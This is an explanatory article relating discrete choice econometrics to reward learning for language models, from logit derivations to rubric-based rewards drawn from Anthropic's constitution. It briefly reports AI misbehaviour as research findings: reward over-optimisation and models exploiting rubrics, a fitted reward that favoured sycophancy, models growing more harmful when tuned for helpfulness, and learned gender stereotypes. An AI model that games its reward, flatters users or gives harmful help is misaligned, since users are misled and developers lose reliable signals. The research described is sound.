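# Discrete choice econometrics and attribute-based reward learning

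## The choice model that economics and reward learning share

Discrete choice econometrics is the branch of economics that estimates what people value from the options they pick. A person picks exactly one of several separate options, such as going to work by car, bus or train. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives the examples of a customer buying one of several competing products, a firm deciding which technology to use, and a student marking an answer on a multiple-choice test. Economists use many such choices to estimate a weight for each attribute of the options, such as price, travel time or number of transfers. The weights help forecast demand for a new option or put a money value on an hour of travel time saved.

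Developers of AI systems do something similar when they train a language model on preferences. A model that has only been pretrained has learned just to continue text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, followed by stray dates and other web-page text. Turning such a model into an assistant takes three steps. First, the developer trains it on example answers until it responds to questions. Second, annotators, who may be people or other AI models, compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and the developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response. Third, the language model writes many new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes responses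 like the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers also train on the result of the check. Preferences still supply the reward for qualities such as tone, which Lambert describes as hard to quantify.

The comparison step is a discrete choice problem. An annotator chooses between two responses much as a commuter chooses between the bus and the car, and developers model the annotator's choices with nearly the same equation that economists use for the commuter's. Economists have used that equation since the 1970s and know a good deal about how its results can mislead. How much of their experience applies to reward learning depends on which parts of the model the two fields share, and on what changes when developers train a system to score highly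 on the estimate instead of only interpreting it, as economists do.

### From utility to a choice probability

Take a person who faces several options. A list of numbers φᵢ records the attributes of option i, and a list of weights w says how much one unit of each attribute adds to its appeal. Multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up gives the single number w·φᵢ. The model then sets the utility of option i at

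Uᵢ = μ(w·φᵢ) + εᵢ

and assumes that the person picks the option with the highest utility. The term ε is random, which makes this a random utility model. The factor μ is the scale: the larger it is, the more the attributes dominate the random part, and the more consistently the person chooses.

Psychologists and economists have interpreted ε differently. Psychologists treated individual choice as inherently random. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that McFadden, an economist, treated the person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about the person and the options. Both interpretations lead to the same formula but suggest different remedies. Measuring another attribute will shrink ε if it stands for missing information. But if ε stands for an annotator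 who would answer the same question differently at another time, more attributes will not help, and the developer needs more labels.

To get from utilities to probabilities one has to say how ε behaves. The conditional logit, McFadden's version of the model, assumes that each option's error is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). This is a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the right. Write Vᵢ for the systematic part μ(w·φᵢ), and suppose for a moment that the error of option i has the value t. Option i then beats option j whenever εⱼ falls below t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−(t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))). Since the errors are independent, the chance that i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Averaging the product over every possible t, with the Gumbel density e^(−t)·exp(−e^(−t))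 as the weighting, gives

P(i) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−S·e^(−t)) dt, where S = Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

and the sum in S runs over all the options, i included. Putting u = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of e^(−uS) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. Hence

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

An option's share is its exponentiated utility divided by the sum of the exponentiated utilities of all available options. The formula needs no numerical integration, and Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, attributed its popularity to that simplicity. The formula also implies that the odds between two options never depend on which others are available. Wise and Hausman called this property, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, "quite unrealistic in many choice situations."

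With only two options, A and B, dividing top and bottom by exp(V_A) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))) = σ(V_A − V_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert's textbook reaches it from the other end, by giving each response a positive strength p and setting the chance that i beats j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r produces the same expression. To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible over all the annotated pairs. An econometrician would recognise this quantity as the negative log-likelihood of a two-option logit. If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on differences in attributes.

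Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that for choices between pairs, other error distributions give exactly the same predictions as the Gumbel, provided the difference between two errors follows a logistic curve. Once people also choose among three options, only the Gumbel reproduces the logit formula. Most preference data for language models consists of pairs, so fitting it does not test how annotators would choose from a longer list, and any prediction about those choices depends entirely on the Gumbel assumption.

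### Weights as trade-offs

Suppose annotators care about two attributes of a response, accuracy with a weight of 1.0 and brevity with a weight of 0.5, and let μ be 1. Response A scores 3 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, and response B scores 2 on both. The systematic utilities are 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 for A and 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 for B. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so annotators prefer A in roughly 62 of 100 comparisons. In the other 38, they may prefer B for something the two attributes don't cover, so those choices need not be mistakes.

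The weights also imply an exchange rate. One unit of accuracy is worth two units of brevity, since 1.0/0.5 = 2, so a response with accuracy 2 and brevity 3 would tie with A. Economists routinely read their estimates this way. If a minute of travel lowers utility by 0.04 and a dollar of fare lowers it by 0.20, the traveller will pay up to 20 cents to save a minute, or 12 dollars to save an hour. Economists call this ratio of the attribute's weight to the weight on money willingness to pay.

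Such a ratio deserves more caution than either weight alone. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) describe a substantive problem with the standard error of this widely used calculation. If the range of uncertainty around the estimated cost weight in the denominator extends close to zero, the ratio can take almost any size. A response has no fare, so a developer who wants exchange rates must put some other attribute in the denominator. If annotators barely care about brevity, the estimated value of accuracy in units of brevity will vary widely from one sample to the next, even if the weight on accuracy is precise.

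### What choices identify

Choices reveal only differences in utility, because adding 10 to the utility of every option changes no ranking. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2023), which applies econometric choice models to learning from human feedback, handles this as economists do, by setting the utility of one reference option to zero.

In a reward model the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for an answer to a tax question therefore does not mean that the poem is better. Characteristics of the chooser also drop out, because they are the same for every option. Rodríguez explains in *The Conditional Logit Model* that the conditional logit can include characteristics of the person, such as income, alongside attributes of the options, such as cost. But income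 can affect the choice only by changing the weight on some attribute, for instance by making a bus fare matter less.

A second limit is that the data determine only the product μ·w, not μ and w separately. In the example above, μ was 1 and the weights were (1.0, 0.5). Setting μ to 2 and the weights to (0.5, 0.25) gives the same utilities and probabilities. The chapter *Multiple Choice* in Hansen's econometrics textbook explains that analysts therefore fix the scale of the errors by convention, and the scale of the coefficients then "has no interpretive meaning". The same limit appears in machine-learning theory in different notation. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) divides the difference in reward by a randomness level, which corresponds to 1/μ, so doubling both the reward and the randomness leaves every choice probability unchanged.

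Ratios of weights don't depend on μ, because it cancels. Suppose two groups of annotators both value accuracy twice as much as brevity. The careful group, with a μ of 3, prefers A to B with probability σ(1.5), about 0.82, while the hurried group, with a μ of 0.5, does so with probability σ(0.25), about 0.56. When the groups are fitted separately, the careful group's weights are six times as large as the hurried group's, but the accuracy weight is twice the brevity weight in both.

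In an extreme case, the data cannot determine the absolute size of the weights. Suppose that some set of weights scores the chosen response higher in every pair, as may happen when a single, very consistent LLM judge (a language model that does the comparing) produces all the labels. Multiplying those weights by 10 makes every observed choice more probable, and multiplying them by 100 makes it more probable still, so the likelihood has no maximum. Yao and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming an upper limit on the length of the weight vector. In practice, the fitted size will depend on how long the developer trains the reward model and on any penalty for large weights, neither of which carries information about the annotators.

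### When people differ

The model so far gives everyone the same weights. Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* lists "insufficiently heterogeneous" first among the plain logit's faults, and economists have two standard ways to fix this.

A mixed logit lets the weights vary continuously across people. Each person chooses by the logit formula with a personal w, the population's weights follow a distribution f(w), and the predicted share of an option is the average of the logit probability over that distribution:

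P(i) = ∫ [exp(w·φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·φⱼ)] f(w) dw.

The analyst picks a family for f, often the normal, and estimates its means and spreads. (The scale μ is folded into w here.)

A latent-class logit replaces the continuous distribution of weights with a few groups. Each group has its own weights and share of the population, and the analyst estimates both without knowing which group each person belongs to. An option's predicted share is the average of its logit probabilities across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the population.

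Neither gives the same answer as a logit with average weights. If 60 per cent of annotators have weights of 1.5 on accuracy and 0 on brevity, and the rest have 0.25 and 1.25, the average weights are again exactly 1.0 and 0.5. The first group prefers A with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.27, so the overall probability is about 0.60, compared with 0.62 from the average weights. The two forecasts are close, but the average hides a large disagreement between the groups. Two fifths of the annotators prefer B most of the time, yet a single reward model fitted to the pooled data ranks A first for everybody.

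### Training on the estimate

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls economics an "inference culture", whose central task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning a "control culture", whose task is to act in it. The contrast is somewhat too neat, since governments also act on economists' forecasts, for example when building railways, but it helps show where the two fields' uses of the shared model differ. An economist who has estimated μ·w usually wants either a trade-off, in which μ cancels, or a forecast of choices by similar people, which depends only on the product, so there is seldom a need to separate μ from w. A developer instead uses the estimate as the target of an optimisation.

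Developers rarely let a language model maximise reward without restraint, because the reward is only a proxy for what they want and, as Lambert warns, is prone to over-optimisation. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the probability after training. The developer maximises

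average reward under π − τ · KL(π, π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) under π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. The number τ sets the price of departure; many papers write it as β.

The best possible policy has a simple form. For a given prompt, define a new distribution π̂ by multiplying π₀(y|x) by exp(r(x,y)/τ) and dividing by the total Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra shows that the developer's objective equals τ·log Z(x) − τ·KL(π, π̂). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best when π equals π̂. The optimum is therefore

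π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x).

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that this too is a model from the discrete choice literature, in which a decision maker's choices are random because precision takes effort. RLHF thus uses choice theory twice, once to describe the annotator and once to describe the trained policy. The second description holds exactly only at the optimum. Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over all possible responses, so training algorithms approach the optimum by sampling and may stop short of it.

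A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt does no harm, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) alike. The absolute size of the reward is another matter, since r stands inside an exponential. Suppose nearly all the responses of the starting model have an accuracy of 2 and a brevity of 2, for a reward of 3. One time in a thousand it gives a curt reply with an accuracy of 1 and a brevity of 24, for a reward of 13. With τ at 1, training multiplies the odds of the curt reply by exp(10), about 22,000, and its probability rises from 0.1 per cent to about 96 per cent. Now let the annotators hold the same priorities but choose half as consistently. The fitted weights are (0.5, 0.25), the gap in reward is 5, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, and the curt reply ends up at roughly 13 per cent. Accuracy is worth two units of brevity in both cases. An economist who reported the exchange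 rate would have written the same number twice, and the two trained models would behave nothing alike. (No annotator in the earlier example had seen a brevity above 2, incidentally. The linear formula supplies the 13 by extrapolation.)

Halving both the reward and τ changes nothing, so a developer who tries several values of τ and keeps the one that works best has, in effect, normalised the scale. A single overall scale factor is therefore only a minor problem. But one value of τ can correct only one factor. If the scale differs between annotators or between kinds of prompt, some parts of the reward will have more influence than others only because the annotators behind them chose more consistently.

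Some training algorithms also rescale the reward themselves. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying the reward by a constant therefore has no effect on the scores used for learning. But the rescaling also removes real differences in how much responses vary in quality, so the scores for a prompt whose responses are nearly equal are spread as widely as those for a prompt with one excellent response and one harmful one.

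The choice model still matters when the developer doesn't train a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization takes the formula for the optimum and solves it for the reward. The difference in reward between two responses then equals τ times the difference in log(π/π₀), because Z(x) cancels out. The developer substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. The method still assumes that the annotators' errors are Gumbel, or at least that their differences are logistic, and that everyone has the same weights.

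### From freeway routes to language models

The model comes from psychology. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each object a person judges produces a random value, and that the person picks the object with the highest value. He tentatively assumed that these values were normally distributed. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce instead started with a rule that choice probabilities should obey and derived the ratio formula from it. As Yellott recounts, Luce's tables showed that the two theories make almost identical predictions for pairs, and Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley then found that replacing Thurstone's normal distribution with the Gumbel makes them agree exactly.

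According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, McFadden came to the problem in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley asked for help with data on where California's highway department had chosen to put freeways. He finished the solution in 1968, well after the student's thesis. The general method circulated in his 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and appeared in print in 1974. It added an economic interpretation to the psychology by building utility from measured attributes such as cost and waiting time, so the estimates could apply to an option that did not exist yet.

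The first serious trial of the choice model was BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15 per cent of work trips, while the choice model, fitted to a survey of travellers before the line opened, predicted 6.3 per cent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Reward models can have the same problem. Developers commonly judge them by how often they predict an annotator's choice, and a model can score well on that test even if its individual weights are wrong, as long as the errors offset each other in the kind of comparison tested. The errors may stop offsetting when training produces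 a different kind of response.

Engineers reached the same equations through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. They commonly assume that the reward is linear in a set of attributes. Zeng and colleagues describe estimation under this assumption as finding the most random policy whose average attributes match the demonstrator's, with the attribute weights as the multipliers that enforce the match. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, for sequential decisions, this kind of reward learning and econometric choice estimation are the same maximum-likelihood problem. Roboticists could work with short lists of attributes they wrote by hand, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. Learning from comparisons spread from simulated control tasks to summarising text, then to following instructions, and became widely known with the release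 of ChatGPT.

Some attributes in current AI systems are hand-written, meaning that a person defines them and a program measures them, as with the length of a response or the presence of a bulleted list. These are the most similar to the fares and waiting times in models of travel choice. Other attributes, such as accuracy, politeness or respect for privacy, can't be measured directly, so a developer typically asks an LLM judge to score them. The weighted sum of these scores can serve as the reward, an arrangement called a rubric. The judge's errors then enter the attributes themselves, as they would if an economist had to rely on travellers' guesses about journey times.

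In the standard reward model, nobody names the attributes. The developer replaces a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear layer that outputs a single number. The network's last internal state, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, is φ, and the new layer's weights are w. Yao and colleagues treat φ as fixed to simplify the mathematics, but note that training also adjusted φ in OpenAI's 2022 work on instruction-following models.

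The standard reward model has the form of a conditional logit, but its weights are nearly useless for measuring trade-offs. Stretching or rotating the network's internal numbers and changing w to compensate leaves every reward the same, so the ratio of two weights does not measure anything that an annotator cares about. Having more attributes also makes the weights harder to estimate. Each comparison supplies at most one bit of information, and Yao and colleagues report that the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to d/n, for d attributes and n comparisons. If only k of the attributes matter, roughly k·log(d/k) replaces d. With 4,000 attributes of which 20 matter, that is about 106 instead of 4,000, ignoring constants. They expect few attributes to matter because a person choosing a smartphone looks mainly at price, camera and design. That is plausible for named attributes. It is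 less clear that a preference based on three named attributes would also depend on only a few of a network's internal coordinates, since a quality like politeness may be spread across hundreds of them. Interpreting a reward model's weights as trade-offs therefore requires attributes that somebody has written down.

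## A reward built from the attributes in a written constitution

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to build a reward model from named attributes. Go and colleagues asked a language model 13 questions about each response, such as whether it was factually correct and easy to read. The answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the response's length served as the attributes. They estimated the weights by fitting a two-option logit to annotated pairs. To test the reward model, they used it to pick the best of 16 responses and had another language model compare each pick with a random one from the same 16. The pick won 74 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for a standard reward model built on the same small language model.

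Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a much longer list, which they drew from the detailed constitution that the AI company Anthropic has published on how its model Claude should behave. They turned the constitution into separately scored criteria, estimated a weight for each, changed some of the weights by hand and trained models on the result. An economist would recognise every step before the weights were changed. Economists estimate what commuters will pay for a faster bus, but they don't use the estimates to change commuters' tastes.

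### From a document to 89 scores

Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide the constitution into sections and assign each to a sub-agent, which listed as criteria the behaviours that the section encourages or rules out. Each criterion has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scale with each level described, and notes for the grader. One criterion measures how far a response gives way to a clever argument for violating an absolute prohibition. A response scores 0 if it holds firm or if nobody made such an argument, 1 if it concedes something rhetorically, and 2 if it violates the prohibition or comes close.

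The researchers then revised the list until each criterion covered one behaviour and a higher score always meant more of it. They replaced a single criterion for political balance with two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. A response that argues both sides well and one that avoids the subject are equally balanced, but only the first scores high on both new criteria. The researchers also made overly harsh and overly soft feedback separate criteria, so a weighted sum can penalise both. A single weight on a harsh-to-soft scale could penalise only one of them.

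Some behaviours can't be identified from a single response. If a model praises a poem, it may be sycophantic, telling the user what they want to hear, or the poem may be good. For sycophancy and discrimination, the grader therefore gets a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion or the demographic details removed, and scores how much the substance of the answer changed.

The full list has 329 criteria, about 60 per cent of them from the parts of the constitution on avoiding harm and being helpful. The reward uses only 89 of the 329. The weight of an attribute can't be estimated from choices if the attribute is the same for every option, so Gaebler and colleagues kept the criteria whose scores varied enough in at least one of their four test settings. The threshold was an entropy of about 0.47 bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no attribute present in one response out of ten. They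 also kept every criterion whose weight they planned to change. The reward leaves out the other 240, so a model trained on it could get better or worse on those criteria without changing its score.

### Weights from rankings

The study built a separate reward for each of three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model did the grading and ranking for its own training. To rank responses, the model received the whole constitution, a prompt and several candidate responses, and picked the response that best fitted the constitution's principles. The researchers then removed that response and asked the model to pick again from the rest, until every response was ranked.

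The logit extends easily to rankings by treating a ranking of J options as J − 1 separate choices, each from the options that remain. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model, and economists call it the rank-ordered logit. Take three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first comes top with probability e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), about 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), about 0.73. The full ranking therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. Gaebler and colleagues set the reward to w·φ, where φ holds the 89 scores, and chose the weights w that made the observed rankings most probable.

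People ranking a long list in a survey may take less care over the lower places, and a single scale μ for all the choices would then be wrong. Gaebler and colleagues asked a new question for each place, which makes the data match the formula, but a model may still choose less consistently among four poor responses than among nine mixed ones.

Rankings also yield more information per prompt than pairs. Each model ranked the responses to 200 prompts in each of four settings, with nine responses to a political question, five to a request for feedback, four to a harmful request and two to a request for job advice. This gave roughly 3,200 choices from which to estimate 89 weights. As a check, the researchers compared the resulting rewards with five neural reward models. On harmful requests, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as closely as the neural models agreed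 with one another. Agreement was weaker for GPT-OSS, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and generally weaker in the other settings. Gaebler and colleagues treat the comparison only as evidence that the rankings are plausible, since the neural models may themselves have learned to reward bad behaviour.

### Changing the weights by hand

To shift a model's politics, the researchers added a term to the reward:

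(b/2) · s · (right − left)

Here "right" and "left" are the scores for conservative and liberal argument, s is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate responses, and b is the setting that was varied, mostly between −3 and 3. With b at 3, one more level of conservative argument raises the reward by 1.5 standard deviations of the original reward. Measuring the change in standard deviations makes it comparable across the three rewards, whose scales may differ.

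The researchers trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. For each of 1,000 prompts, they selected the response with the highest reward from a fixed pool and trained the model to reproduce it. The selection depends only on the order of the rewards, so their overall scale does not matter, whereas it would matter if a developer were balancing reward against a penalty. Other researchers have observed models exploiting rubrics in reinforcement learning, but there is much less opportunity for that here because the model never searches for new high-scoring responses.

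The political questions covered 25 topics. The researchers kept seven of these, including abortion and guns, out of training. Another language model judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each answer better. As b rose, all three models moved towards conservative positions, including on the seven unseen topics. The range of their positions was comparable to the spread among a collection of existing models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread.

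Raising the weight on four helpfulness criteria made all three models more helpful with harmful requests and also more harmful. This is partly because the researchers had selected requests, from an existing dataset, for which annotators judged the more helpful of two responses to be less safe. The result therefore shows that a developer can choose how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness when the two conflict. It does not apply to ordinary requests, where a helpful answer is usually harmless.

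The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially the versions of Gemma trained to be strongly conservative. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, but each test had only 200 items, so a loss of three or four percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers trained each version only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

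The fitted weight on sycophancy in Gemma's reward was positive, even though Anthropic's constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy and Gemma was given the constitution while ranking. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and for the opposite fault of disagreeing with users to look independent. To test the trained models, they asked each one to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for a user who didn't. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions.

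In the last experiment, the undesirable attribute was missing from the rubric. The models recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men, to a person with a female or male name. The researchers flipped a growing share of the preference labels towards the stereotypical job, until every label favoured it. Models trained with neural reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has a criterion for how much the advice depends on demographic details but none for which group the difference favours, so no weight could reward stereotypes directly. The rubric-based reward could fit the biased labels only through the random part of utility or through a criterion that happened to correlate with the bias.

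The comparison was somewhat uneven, though. Hiring pairs made up only about a sixteenth of the choices used to fit the rubric's weights, because the researchers kept the unaltered rankings from the other three settings. The neural reward models had already learned from other preference data, but their additional training used only hiring pairs, and twice as many as the rubric's. The rubric may have been stable partly because hiring pairs were such a small share of its data.

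### Attributes that vary together

Economists who want to know what commuters would pay for a faster bus often ask them to choose between hypothetical buses. In such a stated-choice survey, the researcher might use fares of one, two and three dollars and journey times of 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and pair every fare with every time equally often, so that fare and time are uncorrelated. In data on actual journeys, the faster option usually costs more, so it can be hard to separate the effects of price and speed on people's choices.

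The political responses in Gaebler and colleagues' study come closest to such a design, because the instructions for writing them set the strength of the argument on each side separately. For instance, a response might make a brief, modest case for the left and a strong one for the right. In the feedback task, each text appears once with an approving user and once with a disapproving one, and the five candidate responses cover all five ratings. If Gemma had favoured generous ratings, this would have raised the weight on sycophancy in one half of the data and lowered it in the other, so the positive weight is unlikely to be a side effect of generosity.

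Most of the 89 criteria had no such protection. The researchers set one or two attributes through the instructions, and an LLM judge scored whatever else the text contained. A strong argument is likely to be more detailed and confident than a weaker one. In the pools for harmful requests, the researchers deliberately linked harm to usable detail. The instructions for softening a harmful response were to make it vaguer or milder, so the two rose and fell together.

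Correlation of this kind makes the individual weights imprecise. If two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight in a linear regression is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and a logit behaves similarly. The sum of the two weights may still be estimated precisely, so the reward can predict well until training breaks the correlation.

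Go and colleagues' results show that an individual weight may mean little. Their attributes were mostly positively correlated, and they fitted the reward twice to the same dataset of human preferences, changing only the language model that scored the responses. The weight on readability was +0.184 with GPT-3.5 as the grader and −0.120 with the smaller Flan-T5. The weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037, while the weight on taking the user's context into account rose from 0.043 to 0.420. These changes don't reflect different human preferences, since both fits used the same ones. Correlated attributes and different grading errors are enough to produce such changes, and so is the penalty that Go and colleagues placed on large weights, which can shift weight from one attribute to a similar one. They describe the order of the weights as generally consistent. That is accurate for sufficient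 detail and factual accuracy, which ranked near the top in both fits, but less accurate for the other attributes.

One remedy is to constrain the signs of the weights. Gaebler and colleagues refitted their rewards so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. They left the two political criteria unconstrained, and training gave qualitatively similar results. The constraint removes a perverse incentive, but a correlated criterion may then account for some of the variation that the constrained one had explained.

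Another remedy is to remove overlapping criteria before fitting a model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, represented each criterion as a vector based on its meaning and added criteria one at a time, each time choosing the one that added the most new information. They needed only 70 preference pairs, and an 8-billion-parameter judge using the resulting rubric scored 80.9 per cent on a test of reward models, against 78.2 per cent for a specialised model trained on 26 million pairs. The method has two drawbacks for measuring trade-offs. Criteria with different meanings can still be correlated in actual responses, as harm and detail were above. The judge also makes one overall judgement from the whole rubric, so there are no weights to interpret.

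### Noise in the scores

Unlike a fare, an accuracy score is a language model's estimate. Suppose again that annotators weigh accuracy at 1.0 and brevity at 0.5, and that each attribute has a variance of 1. A program measures brevity exactly, but the judge's accuracy score contains a random error with a variance of 0.5. If accuracy and brevity are unrelated, a linear regression with unlimited data would estimate the weight on accuracy as 1/(1 + 0.5), about 0.67, and the weight on brevity as 0.5. Econometricians call this underestimate of the accuracy weight attenuation. It occurs because a third of the variance in the accuracy score is noise that has no effect on anyone's choice.

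If the two attributes have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because short answers leave less room for mistakes, the same calculation gives 0.6 for accuracy and 0.7 for brevity. Brevity gains weight because it carries some information about the accuracy that the judge failed to record. One unit of accuracy then appears to be worth less than one unit of brevity, when it is actually worth two. A logit would give nearly the same ratio, but both weights would be somewhat smaller because the grading error also adds to the random part of utility. More preference data would not help, because the error is in the accuracy grades.

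Repeated grading would help if the errors were independent. The average of four scores would have an error variance of 0.125, and the estimates would move to 0.86 and 0.57. Gaebler and colleagues suggest averaging over several passes to reduce the sycophancy that remained after training. In their experiments, even a large penalty could select the more sycophantic response if the grader had given it the lower sycophancy score. But they graded at a temperature of zero, where a model gives almost the same answer every time, so the extra passes would need some randomness or a different grader. Averaging would not correct a misunderstanding that the grader repeats on every pass. It would also take considerable compute, since Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million grades.

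These calculations assume that the grading errors are unrelated to the choices, which is doubtful when the same model grades and ranks the responses. If Gemma overrates a fluent response on accuracy and also ranks it higher for its fluency, the error will inflate the weight on accuracy. Travel surveys can have the same problem when people who like the train underestimate how long it takes. Using different models to grade and rank would make shared errors less likely, though models trained on similar text may still make the same errors.

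### Testing the weighted sum

Even with perfect scores, a weighted sum values one more unit of accuracy the same at every level and lets enough of one attribute make up for a lack of any other. But the constitution includes lines that Claude must never cross, however useful the result. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that vetoes and strict priorities need a different specification. A large enough weight can imitate a veto because the scores on the other criteria are bounded, but rankings will produce a weight that large only if some pools contain a response that crosses a line and is excellent in every other way. For infinite weights, Gaebler and colleagues first selected the best responses on the targeted criterion, then used the rest of the reward only to choose among them.

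The RESET test is a standard econometric check for linearity. The analyst fits the linear model, adds squares or higher powers of its predictions, and checks whether the added terms explain anything more. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, note that a failed test does not show which form to use instead. They also cite a survey in which only 15 of the 83 papers that needed to check linearity did so directly.

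Kitch and Shah's method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. It fits a function under that restriction, penalises the function's distance from the nearest linear function, and uses held-out data to set the penalty's weight. When the true relationship is linear, the result is close to that of linear regression. In one simulation, the overall rating depended only on the lower of two weighted scores, so a high score on one criterion could not offset a low score on the other. Linear regression's error was about 1.2 times the new method's with 50 observations and more than 13 times with 1,000.

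The gain on real data was smaller. Kitch and Shah used hundreds of thousands of Tripadvisor reviews in which guests rated a hotel overall and on six aspects, such as cleanliness and location. They separated the error that a better function could remove from the noise that remains because guests who give identical ratings on the six aspects still give different overall ratings. Their method cut the removable error by as much as 69 per cent compared with linear regression, but the improvement was modest relative to the noise. A weighted sum is therefore adequate for predicting the next guest's rating. The improvement matters more to a developer who trains on the function, because noise largely averages out over many ratings, while an error in the function pushes every selection in the same direction.

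A wrong form can also distort the weights. Kitch and Shah prove that linear regression can rank two criteria in the wrong order, or find a difference between criteria that matter equally. For example, suppose a response is good only if it is both accurate and clear, and take 30 responses that are only accurate, 10 that are only clear and 10 that are both. Fitting a weighted sum without a constant gives accuracy a weight of 0.14 and clarity a weight of 0.43. Clarity appears three times as important because fewer responses were only clear than only accurate. The mix of responses in a candidate pool can therefore change the weights even when everyone has the same preferences.

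For a rubric with a few levels per criterion, economists would usually start with a simpler test by giving each level its own weight. With 89 criteria, that might mean estimating 200 to 350 weights from about 3,200 choices, which is possible but would worsen the problem of correlated attributes.

### Equal weights as a rival

Given these difficulties, a developer might skip estimation and weight all criteria equally. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, compared equal weights with weights based on importance. They had a language model judge which criterion in each pair was more important for a given prompt, and derived the weights from those judgments rather than from choices between responses. On all six benchmarks they tested, scores using the importance weights picked the response labelled as preferred more often than scores using equal weights, by 1.3 to 4.2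 percentage points. On RubricBench, for example, accuracy rose from 77.1 to 79.5 per cent.

The average gain was about 2.6 points. The strongest competing method gained about 1.7 points, although it ignores importance and only reduces the weights of criteria whose scores are correlated. Much of the harm from equal weights may thus come from counting the same quality several times. Yang and colleagues also tuned two settings of their method separately for each benchmark, so its remaining advantage is probably slightly overstated.

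The choice of weights had larger effects after training. Yang and colleagues used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.7 per cent before training, 19.1 after training with equal weights and 23.5 with importance weights. The corresponding figures for a stronger 4-billion-parameter model were 42.1, 43.7 and 46.4.

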